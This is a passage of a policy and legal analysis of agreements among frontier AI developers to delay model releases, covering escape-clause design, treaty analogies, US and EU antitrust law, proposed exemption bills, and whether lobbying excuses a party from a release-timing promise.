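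The new version is at least more transparent. Anthropic previously had to amend the policy to escape a commitment, and now the conditions for doing so are in the public text. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt costly safeguards or pause.

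### How one release can free every member

Suppose members A, B, C and D have finished models that score 65, 71, 78 and 85 on a common test. Their agreement lets a member release its model as soon as any other company has released one that scores at least 90% as high.

An outsider now releases a model that scores 60. That is 92% of A's score, so A may release, but only 85% of B's, so B may not. But A's model scores 92% as high as B's, so once A releases, B may too. B's release then allows C to release, and C's allows D to. A model that scores 60 has led to the release of one that scores 85, without anybody breaking the agreement.

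The members can stop this by counting only releases by outsiders. In the example, A would then be the only member free to release. They could also let a member release only a model that is no more capable than the outsider's, and only with the same kind of access. An outsider's preview for 50 customers would then not justify a member publishing its weights. The shared auditor should test the outsider's model before any member acts, since a company that wants to release has an incentive to overrate it.

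These limits would cost the members some sales. D would have to let a weaker product win customers while it held back a much better one. It might accept that for 60 days, but probably not for a year.

### Does waiting alone only change who leads?

The companies argue that they need such clauses because a careful firm that waits alone gives up its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic argues in its policy that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. OpenAI makes a similar case for common standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and says its pause in September hurt its competitive position. Amodei believes a leading company has more influence on how others behave, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole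 field.

Whether a pause by one developer only changes who leads depends on its length. Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B and pauses for three. The world's most capable model arrives three months later, and A is still ahead. If A pauses for six months, B catches up after four, and the last two months only change who leads. A leader can therefore delay the most capable model by up to the length of its lead, while a firm level with its rivals can't delay it at all. This supports Anthropic's decision to make its promise depend on having a lead.

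This assumes B keeps the same pace whatever A does. B might slow down if it no longer had A's products to copy or A's lead to chase, or speed up if it saw a chance to win. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious and make an international deal more likely. The companies' argument leaves out this possible effect on rivals. It also assumes the leader is more careful than whoever would replace it, which most companies probably believe about themselves.

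### Escape clauses that cost something to use

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in trade agreements. Governments promise each other low tariffs, but each knows that a future surge of imports could create irresistible pressure at home to protect an industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled this in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) and found that an escape clause can make an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last, provided that using it carries a penalty. Without a penalty, governments use the clause all the time. But a government under severe pressure will break the agreement instead if the penalty is worse than the consequences of breaking it.

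The same logic applies to the invented payoffs from earlier sections. In an ordinary month, a member gains 6 by releasing early. Suppose it would gain 30 in an exceptional month, perhaps just before it has to raise money. If it breaks the agreement, the members race for four months, which costs it about 14 in today's money.

| Fee for releasing early | Ordinary month | Exceptional month |
|---|---|---|
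| 3 | Pays and releases | Pays and releases |
| 10 | Waits | Pays and releases |
| 20 | Waits | Releases without paying, and a race begins |

If the fee is between 6 and 14, the firm uses the clause only when it has an unusually strong reason, and the agreement survives. A bond would let the members charge a higher fee. If the firm also forfeited a bond of 13 for defecting, a breach would cost it about 27, so it would pay a fee of 20 rather than break the agreement.

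The members can safely share the fee for using the escape clause among themselves, because a firm that uses the clause admits to releasing early and nobody has to accuse it. Sharing a forfeited bond would tempt them to make false accusations. The fee should rise with the firm's revenue, or it would deter only the poorer members.

The members could place other burdens on a firm that releases early, such as requiring it to publish a reason. That burden is very light if the firm can write whatever it likes, but heavier if the auditor checks the facts or the firm is legally liable for a false statement.

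A firm could also make up for an early release by waiting longer with its next model. Suppose it releases one model 30 days early and the next is due in six months. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, an extra 30 days then would count for the firm as only 22 days now. It would have to add about 41 days to cancel the gain, and more if using the clause is to leave it worse off. The members should not let it release early again until it has served the extra wait, and they should hold a deposit in case it leaves the agreement first.

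Unlike a tariff, which mostly harms foreign exporters whose governments help negotiate the escape clause, an early AI release may harm people who have no say in the agreement. A firm that expects to gain 30 units will pay a fee of 10 even if its model is likely to do 100 units of damage to everyone else. Firms should therefore be able to use the clause only to shorten the wait that remains after a model has passed the tests for dangerous capabilities.

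### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, by 1996. A government could ask for an exemption for an essential use. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative existed. A panel of technical experts assessed the request, and the parties to the treaty then decided how many tonnes to allow for a particular year. The main exempted use was in asthma inhalers.

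Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year got an extra ten years, and a fund financed by richer countries helped them switch. A timing agreement could borrow several of these features. Applicants had to prove their need, exemptions had a fixed size and an end date, and developing countries got extra time only if they used little of the chemicals.

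The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to approve exemptions collectively, but they were not always strict. Developed countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, yet the parties let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 level that year for "critical uses".

The comparison with the ozone treaty fails mainly because a developer that uses a new model under an exemption may build a better one with it. A tonne of CFCs in inhalers did limited damage and did not help the manufacturer invent a more powerful CFC. The treaty could also give developing countries ten extra years to comply because their consumption was small, whereas a trailing AI developer might take the lead in ten months.

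Inspectors could also count tonnes, while an AI auditor would have to judge what a job was for and where its results went. The treaty's parties normally met once a year, which is far too slow for a 60-day wait. AI developers would also be voting on a competitor's product, whereas the governments that voted on an inhaler exemption were not usually selling a rival inhaler. The developers would therefore do better to agree on the criteria in advance and let the shared auditor apply them.

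## Whether competition law lets rivals bind one another

An agreement that settled all of these terms might still be illegal. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, as firms do when they promise not to sell their new models for 60 days. In the United States, the main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

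Nearly every contract restrains someone's trade, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Under the rule of reason, a court studies the market and weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement once someone proves it exists, without considering any justification. The per se rule applies to rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, because such agreements almost always hurt customers.

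Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, counts agreements that limit a product's development or availability as output restrictions, and thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as one. It isn't obvious that a pause restricts output, because a developer could still sell as much of its old model as it liked during the waiting period. Holland & Knight expects the choice of legal test to decide the case. If a court found that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it.

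Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an output restriction. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives two possible reasons: judges may have little experience with that kind of arrangement, or the industry may need rules among competitors to have a product at all. Sports leagues are the standard example of the second, because teams cannot hold a match without agreeing on rules. AI developers can build models without such an agreement, so they would have to rely on the courts' inexperience with release-timing agreements.

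Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. If they prove that a 60-day wait cost them $200 million, the members would owe $600 million. The customers could collect all of it from any one member, even one that released early, because making the agreement is itself the offence. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

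An investigation would be burdensome even if it found no wrongdoing. The French technology site Clubic reports that one could last several years and require millions of pages of documents, with investigators holding the devices of several hundred employees.

### The terms that prove the agreement

Anyone bringing a case under section 1 has to prove that the firms agreed. Members of an ordinary cartel hide their agreement, so investigators must look for evidence of it in emails and phone records. A release-timing agreement of the kind described in earlier sections would provide most of the proof: a signed text with dates, notices between members, an auditor's reports and a bond. As Felstead points out, a pause needs commitment, notification, verification and penalties to work, and these features also establish that the firms agreed and on what terms.

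A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a looser arrangement, in which each developer announces its own waiting period, watches what the others do and drops the wait if they don't follow. Firms that merely respond to each other's public behaviour do not break section 1. But the developers would have no shared auditor or bond, and each would define its own terms.

A loose arrangement is not entirely safe either, because courts can infer an agreement from what firms say and do. The FTC can also act against an offer that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, whose chief executive had signaled on a public investor call that the company would stop a price war if its rival did too. Anthropic's public offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same has a similar form, though it concerns safety rather than price, which is an important difference.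 No agency is known to have objected to it.

### Grading the versions of coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing carry very different legal risks. The table gives the assessments in Felstead's 2025 paper.

| Version | Do rivals agree with each other? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each really decides alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, in a contract to stop work | Considerable, with a danger of per se condemnation |
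| Mutual auditor | Each signs only with the auditor, but one firm's failed test stops the others | Lower than for a pausing agreement, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Required pausing | No, each obeys the law | None under antitrust law |

The mutual auditor version is easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But using separate contracts does not rule out a conspiracy. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired when each accepted the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing that the others had received it too. Developers that each signed with one auditor because their rivals were doing so would be in a similar position.

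This conflicts with the earlier findings about enforcement. A fixed 60-day wait is easier to police than one that ends when a model passes its tests, because the end date is clear. But a wait that continues after testing is finished looks more like a simple restriction on sales. Developers could reduce the legal risk by tying the wait to testing, but this would lead to more disputes about when it ends.

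### The engineers who banned competitive bidding

The most damaging precedent for a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

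The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so a defendant could not argue that it was bad for a particular industry. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, because it thought that would amount to repealing the Act.

The argument that competition makes AI developers release dangerous models is very similar. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The scale of the risk is a real difference, but the point about third parties is weaker, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

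The developers would do better to stress that their restriction was narrow. The engineers' ban had no end date and applied to simple projects as well as dangerous ones. An AI waiting period could be short, cover only models above a capability threshold and leave firms free to compete on price. The developers would also need to describe the benefit as one to competition, perhaps by arguing that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, so shared testing helps them choose between suppliers.

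That argument could fail too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one of the antitrust experts asked about agreements to slow AI objected to weighing competitive harm against benefits unrelated to competition. The expert thought the 1978 ruling arguably forbade such weighing, and feared that allowing it would force regulators to consider every fashionable social goal.

### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

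In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution-control equipment. It alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they all accepted, and that they had agreed several times to try to delay it. They settled that autumn without a trial or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from continuing such an agreement and required them to license patents on the equipment royalty-free.

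No court ruled on the allegations against the carmakers, so the case suggests what the government may challenge but not what a judge would decide. The carmakers allegedly agreed on a common date for introducing a technology, which is also the central term of a release-timing agreement. But they were accused of delaying equipment that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying products that might harm it.

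That difference can disappear in practice. Suppose a developer's new model is more capable than the old one and much better at refusing to help with cyberattacks. If the agreement delays the new model's release by 60 days, customers must keep using the old one, with its weaker protection. The members could reduce this problem by letting anyone add improved safeguards to an existing model immediately.

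In 2021 the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW €875 million in total for colluding with Daimler over car emissions. The three companies' diesel cars injected a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so by agreeing on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how much fluid the cars would use. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

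The carmakers broke the law by limiting competition over a technology, which is illegal even without price fixing. An AI agreement that set the same safeguards for everyone and discouraged better ones would repeat their mistake. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in Clubic that a joint agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to a charge of manipulating quality. The members should therefore agree on minimum safeguards and leave each firm free to exceed them, including by waiting longer to release.

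### When a restriction is part of something useful

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe can already be lawful. According to Clubic, he argues that they increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. Under this doctrine, a restriction that would be illegal on its own can be lawful if it is subordinate to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary to it. For example, the buyer of a bakery can usually make the seller promise not to open another one next door for a while.

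Competitors use similar terms in ordinary business. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* describes product swaps, in which one chemical company sells a rival's product so that customers do not run short. It argues that courts should apply the rule of reason to properly structured projects like these, even when the terms touch on price.

To apply the doctrine to AI, suppose four developers pay for a joint testing programme in which each test takes 30 days. A firm that submits its model and waits loses 30 days of sales to a rival that sells immediately. No firm will submit a model unless the others promise to wait too, so the promise makes the testing possible. This is probably the best legal case for a private waiting period.

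Lawrence's claim about output also makes some sense. Suppose an AI disaster would lead governments to ban new models for ten years. A 60-day wait would then increase the expected time that new models were on sale if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If the ban would last only one year, the wait would have to reduce the chance by more than about 16 points. But nobody can measure these probabilities, and experts testifying before a judge would disagree widely about them.

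The argument weakens as the wait becomes less connected to the testing. It is easy to explain a 30-day wait for a 30-day test, but not a promise to wait another month after every model has passed. A general promise to slow down involves no project that the restriction could serve. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a bad position by talking about a slowdown, when they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. That is good advice if the protocols really take that long, but different wording would not help a firm that waited 60 days for tests that took two days.

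### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay suggested in a footnote that companies might coordinate "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) writes that the request would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

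OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane's remark is compatible with Amodei's view that a promise to delay models would need protection, and it does not support the view that OpenAI could safely sign such a promise.

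Officials from both parties have opposed an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use it to keep out new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, argued that developers did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine safety collaboration was already legal.

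These objections have some force, because a company does not need its rival's permission to withhold a dangerous model, and product liability gives it a reason to do so. But if releasing early gives a large enough advantage, each firm may still release too soon, as in the prisoner's dilemma between A and B. Kanter's assurance also does not settle the main question of whether a joint promise to delay would count as genuine collaboration. The legal analysis on Mondaq that collects these remarks treats discussions of release timing as much closer to being illegal than exchanges of threat information.

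David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly. His claim about their motive is hard to test. Alford's simpler explanation is that the companies do not want to slow down alone while their rivals move ahead.

The structural part of Sacks's complaint is stronger. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* observes that a company which helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. It also mentions an April ProMarket analysis arguing that Project Glasswing, the consortium whose members got exclusive early access to Anthropic's Mythos, might break section 1. Even a staged release can therefore create legal risk if competitors organise it together. Some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would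 strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted rejected a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what firms may do. One pointed out that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history is a good reason to require outside supervision of any permission, but a weaker reason to leave honest firms unsure of what the law allows.

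### Routes to permission

The available routes differ greatly in whom they bind and whether they cover a delay. The table shows the status of each on 4 December 2026.

| Route | Protection for a release-timing agreement | Time needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to sue | Often months | Available, but no letter on an AI delay has become public |
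| New agency guidelines | An explanation of how the two federal agencies would judge it | More than nine months so far | No replacement reported |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Covers joint testing but not limits on release | Notice due within 90 days of signing | In force, would need amending |
| Defense Production Act | A defence for an agreement the government sponsors | About three months in a 2020 case | In force, with no such AI agreement public |
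| Banks-Schiff bill | An exemption for delays that address listed risks | Immediate after notice, once enacted | Not enacted |
| Statute imposing a wait | Removes the need for rivals to agree | Unpredictable | No federal statute |

In a business review, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge them. The department can say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. It has long aimed to answer some requests within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it promised answers on urgent health projects within a week. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Customers and states could still sue after a favourable letter, and an unfavourable one would help their case.

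New guidelines would help more firms at once. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the work was still in progress. The experts whose views it published in November were still asking for guidance.

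Restoring the old text alone would do little for frontier developers. It presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the firms together held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for a joint research project. An agreement among the leaders would be pointless if it covered only a fifth of the market. The agencies would have to address delays specifically, perhaps by saying they would apply the rule of reason to a short wait tied to an independent test. Courts might find such guidance persuasive, but it would not bind them.

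The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects. Firms that notify the antitrust agencies of a project also limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. These protections would help a shared testing programme. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products, and a limit on release closely fits that description. It also excludes most restrictions on a member's other research, so it probably wouldn't cover a ban on using a new model to develop its successor.

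Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also raises the possibility that an auditor could qualify as a standards organisation, which the Act protects. The planned standards body might also qualify, but the definition excludes participating companies, so the developers would not be protected.

### Agreements under government sponsorship

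The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a broader defence. Under its section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. That agreement took effect about three months after a public meeting.

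An AI agreement would be an unusual use of the power, since the government has mostly used such agreements to increase or organise supplies, not to hold products back. Members have also usually been free to leave, which would make a bond hard to include. The agreement would also need the president's support, and Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", seems unlikely to make the necessary finding.

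### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the most directly relevant bill in July. News reports and a press release from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describe it as a way for companies to share information about threats. The press release's list of key provisions includes model theft, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not delayed releases. Supporters of the bill include Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

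The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt from competition law agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI whose sole purpose is to reduce certain security risks. Those risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The bill could therefore cover limits on internal use as well as on sales.

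Before starting the delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the notice would stay secret. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta prepared in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required them to send the notice to the FTC as well.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct had another purpose. This could be difficult for a developer that was behind its rivals and gained customers or time from the delay. Members might also find it harder to deny a commercial purpose if the agreement let them share a forfeited bond than if it sent the money to a research fund.

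The bill also has a gap, because it rules out price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts only for the clause on sharing information, not for the clause on delays. Companies might try to use the clause on delays to defend a boycott of a firm that broke the agreement. They would still have to prove that their only purpose was safety, and the attorney general could seek an order to stop them. The attorney general could also stop a delay that seemed likely to increase overall security risks, for instance by giving less careful developers time to take the lead.

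It is uncertain whether the exemption will become law. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the exemption bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) said that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. This leaves it unclear whether the provision was still in the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still debating the contents of the final defence bill at the start of December. If the exemption does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

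### A wait imposed by law

A statute that required every developer to wait would remove the conspiracy problem because, as Felstead argues, a firm that delays a model under legal order has not conspired with anyone. He calls such a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

The statute itself would have to impose the wait. If it only encouraged developers to choose a period together, they would still need an exemption for their discussions. If it required 60 days and the developers privately agreed on 90, it would not protect their agreement to wait the extra 30. And if they agreed that nobody would wait longer than 60 days, their agreement would be like the German carmakers' agreement not to do better than the legal minimum.

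Congress has not come close to passing such a rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on catastrophic AI risk, would require developers to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. By December one of the bill's two authors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but none of the reported duties is a waiting period.

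### European law

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty plays much the same role as section 1, but the Commission need not prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of sensitive information can be enough. A loose understanding about release dates may therefore be riskier in Europe than in the United States.

EU law lets firms try to justify any agreement that restricts competition. Such an agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A short wait for an independent safety test could arguably meet these conditions, but an open-ended slowdown among all the leading firms would be hard to justify under the last two.

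The firms have to judge this for themselves and prove it if challenged. If they are wrong, each can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. American permission does not bind the European Commission, so an agreed delay that covered releases in Europe would need a separate justification under EU law.

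## Whether lobbying for a change in the law excuses a party

A statute that made every developer wait would spare them the antitrust risk of a private agreement. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked lawmakers for new rules. Suppose developer A has promised its rivals to hold each new model for 60 days before release, but releases one after 10 days. When they complain, A replies that only a law can bind the whole industry and that it is paying lobbyists to get one passed.

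A's reply raises three questions. The contract question is whether the agreement releases A from its promise. The antitrust question, which could arise if a customer sues the members, is whether antitrust law protects firms that hold back products while they campaign for a law. The moral question is whether a firm that campaigns has done its duty. The answers can differ, since A might have every right to lobby and still owe the other members its bond.

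### A firm that the law forbids to wait

Contract law generally excuses a firm when a new law makes it illegal to keep a promise. In 1871 an American railway promised Erasmus and Annie Mottley free travel for life to settle their claim over a train collision. Congress banned most free passes in 1906, and the railway stopped renewing theirs. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could not enforce the promise.

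If the government legally required an AI developer to deliver a new model to a ministry on day 10 of a 60-day wait, the developer should be excused only for that delivery. It could still keep the model from everyone else for the remaining 50 days.

A court order against the agreement itself is a less obvious case. It would end the developer's duty to its rivals, but the developer could still choose to wait, because the antitrust problem is the agreement between competitors, not one firm's caution.

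A developer that lobbies for a mandatory wait wants a law that would compel it to do what it has already promised, so it is not in the railway's position. Until that law passes, nothing stops the developer from keeping its promise by leaving the model unreleased on its own servers.

If the law really does obstruct a developer, that developer may have a duty to the other members to try to remove the obstacle. Merger contracts offer a model. Large companies that agree to merge usually promise to use their "best efforts" or "reasonable best efforts" to get approval from regulators. Delaware courts, which hear many of these disputes, read such wording as a duty to take all reasonable steps. A stricter "hell or high water" clause requires the buyer to sell whatever businesses the regulators object to. The contract also sets an outside date, after which either company can end the deal, and both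 must keep their other promises until then.

A release-timing agreement could borrow these terms. If the Justice Department objected to the bond, for example, the members would have to ask for a business review and offer to change or drop the bond. They could not simply declare that the whole agreement no longer binds them.

A promise to make an effort is hard to enforce. The health insurers Anthem and Cigna agreed to merge in 2015, and a federal court blocked the deal in 2017. A Delaware judge found in 2020 that Cigna had broken its promise to help win approval, partly by running a hidden publicity campaign against the merger. He still awarded Anthem nothing, because the antitrust court would probably have blocked the deal anyway. AI developers would have the same trouble proving that a bill failed because one of them lobbied badly. It would be better to excuse a firm only if it proves that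 it made an honest effort.

### A firm that finds waiting expensive

Extra cost alone rarely excuses a party from a contract. After Egypt closed the Suez Canal in 1956, a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to go around Africa, at an extra cost of about 14% of the agreed price. An American court refused to treat the contract as impossible to perform. A developer that loses sales during a wait has a weaker claim than the shipowner, because it agreed to give up those sales.

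The members could still write a lobbying excuse into their agreement, but doing so would probably destroy it. In the invented payoffs from earlier sections, a member earns 10 a month if everyone waits, 16 if it alone releases, and 6 if they all race. If lobbying costs 0.2 a month and excuses a member from waiting, a member could spend 0.2 a month to earn 6 more while the others wait.

| What the members do | Monthly earnings |
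|---|---|
| All wait | 10 each |
| One lobbies and releases while the others wait | 15.8 for that member |
| All lobby and release | 5.8 each |

Every member does better to pay for lobbying and release its model, whatever the others do. Each then earns 5.8, slightly less than it would have with no agreement. None has broken the agreement, so the auditor has no breach to certify and no member forfeits its bond.

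The invented price of lobbying is, if anything, too high. Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The developer in the earlier example, with sales of $100 million a day, gained another $60 million a day by releasing early, which would cover Anthropic's spending for the quarter in about 51 minutes. For a developer of that size, the invented price of 0.2 would mean $60 million a month, roughly 85 times Anthropic's reported monthly average. These filings leave out state lobbying and election spending, but adding them would be unlikely to close the gap.

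The excuse would also give its users a reason to appear to lobby for their own bill while keeping it from reaching a vote. A lone member using the excuse gains 5.8 a month while the bill is pending. If the bill passes, the member has to wait, and if it fails, the excuse disappears.

A can lobby for a law and still wait, because waiting does not use up its lobbying budget. A good lobbying campaign may do more for safety than one firm's wait, since a law would bind outsiders as well as members, but that does not excuse A from waiting.

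### What antitrust law protects

Antitrust law lets rivals lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railways that had run a publicity campaign, partly through front groups, for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court ruled for the railways even though they wanted to damage a competitor, because representative government depends on people being able to tell officials what they want. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to lobbying of executive officials. The doctrine does not cover a sham, such as a string of baseless lawsuits that a firm files only to burden a rival.

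OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to require a 60-day wait, even if they privately hoped the wait would hurt smaller companies. If Congress passed the law, they would not be liable under antitrust law for the resulting delay. It is less clear what they may do together before the law passes.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the protection for lobbying depends on the "source, context, and nature" of a restriction. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390.

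The steelmakers argued that they were influencing a code that governments would turn into law. The U.S. Supreme Court refused them immunity for the harm the code caused on its own in the market, before any government acted. It distrusted a private process in which its own precedent would otherwise let companies with a stake in the outcome write rules against their competitors. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard-Setting Organization* describes a later appeals court ruling that protected companies whose private standard had caused harm only through state regulators' decisions.

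The same distinction would apply to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its members could urge Congress to adopt their testing standard. But if large customers stopped buying from a developer that had failed the standard, the members could not use their hope that it would become law as a defense. *What encompasses petitioning?*, a chapter in a legal handbook on the doctrine, cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that denies immunity to "anticompetitive action in advance of the government's adopting industry's anticompetitive standard". It also cites a 2001 ruling that passive government approval is not enough, so informal support from the White House would not protect a private agreement to delay a release either.

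The closest precedent for withholding models to get a law passed is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). It concerned private lawyers in Washington whom the city paid by the hour to defend poor people in criminal cases. They had lobbied for higher fees since 1982 without success, according to LexPlug's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association Case Brief*. In August 1983 they agreed to take no new cases after 6 September unless the city paid them substantially more. About 90% of the regular lawyers joined the boycott. Within two weeks the city offered to support an increase to $35 an hour, and the lawyers went back to work.

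The lawyers argued that they had been petitioning the government and that better pay would improve representation for poor defendants. The Court held the boycott illegal under the per se rule. In *Noerr*, the restriction on trade would have come from the law the railways wanted. Here, in the Court's words, quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia, "the boycott was the means by which respondents sought to obtain favorable legislation." Holland & Knight cites the case in its warning about agreements to slow AI.

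| What the developers do | Does Noerr-Pennington protect it? |
|---|---|
| Jointly ask Congress for a 60-day wait | Yes |
| Obey the 60-day wait after Congress passes it | Yes, for the delay the law imposes |
| Agree to wait 60 days while the bill is pending | No |
| Jointly withhold new models until Congress passes the bill | No |

A "no" in the table does not make the conduct illegal. It means that a court would apply the ordinary antitrust tests.

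Developers that withheld models to get a safety law might try to distinguish themselves from the lawyers, who wanted more money, by comparing themselves to the organisers of a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. The Court protected that boycott in 1982, and its organisers sought equal treatment and no commercial advantage. The comparison would be hard to maintain if the safety law also raised costs for the developers' rivals, or if the developers wanted the delay partly to catch up with a leader.

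### Whether lobbying satisfies a moral duty

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave lobbying a larger moral role in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an essay about climate change. He asks what moral principle forbids him from driving a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the harm from global warming, and other emissions would cause the same floods and storms if he stayed at home. He tries many principles and finds none that clearly creates a duty not to drive, though he accepts that staying at home might still be morally better. He concludes that governments have to fix the problem, and that an individual's main duty is to press them to do it.

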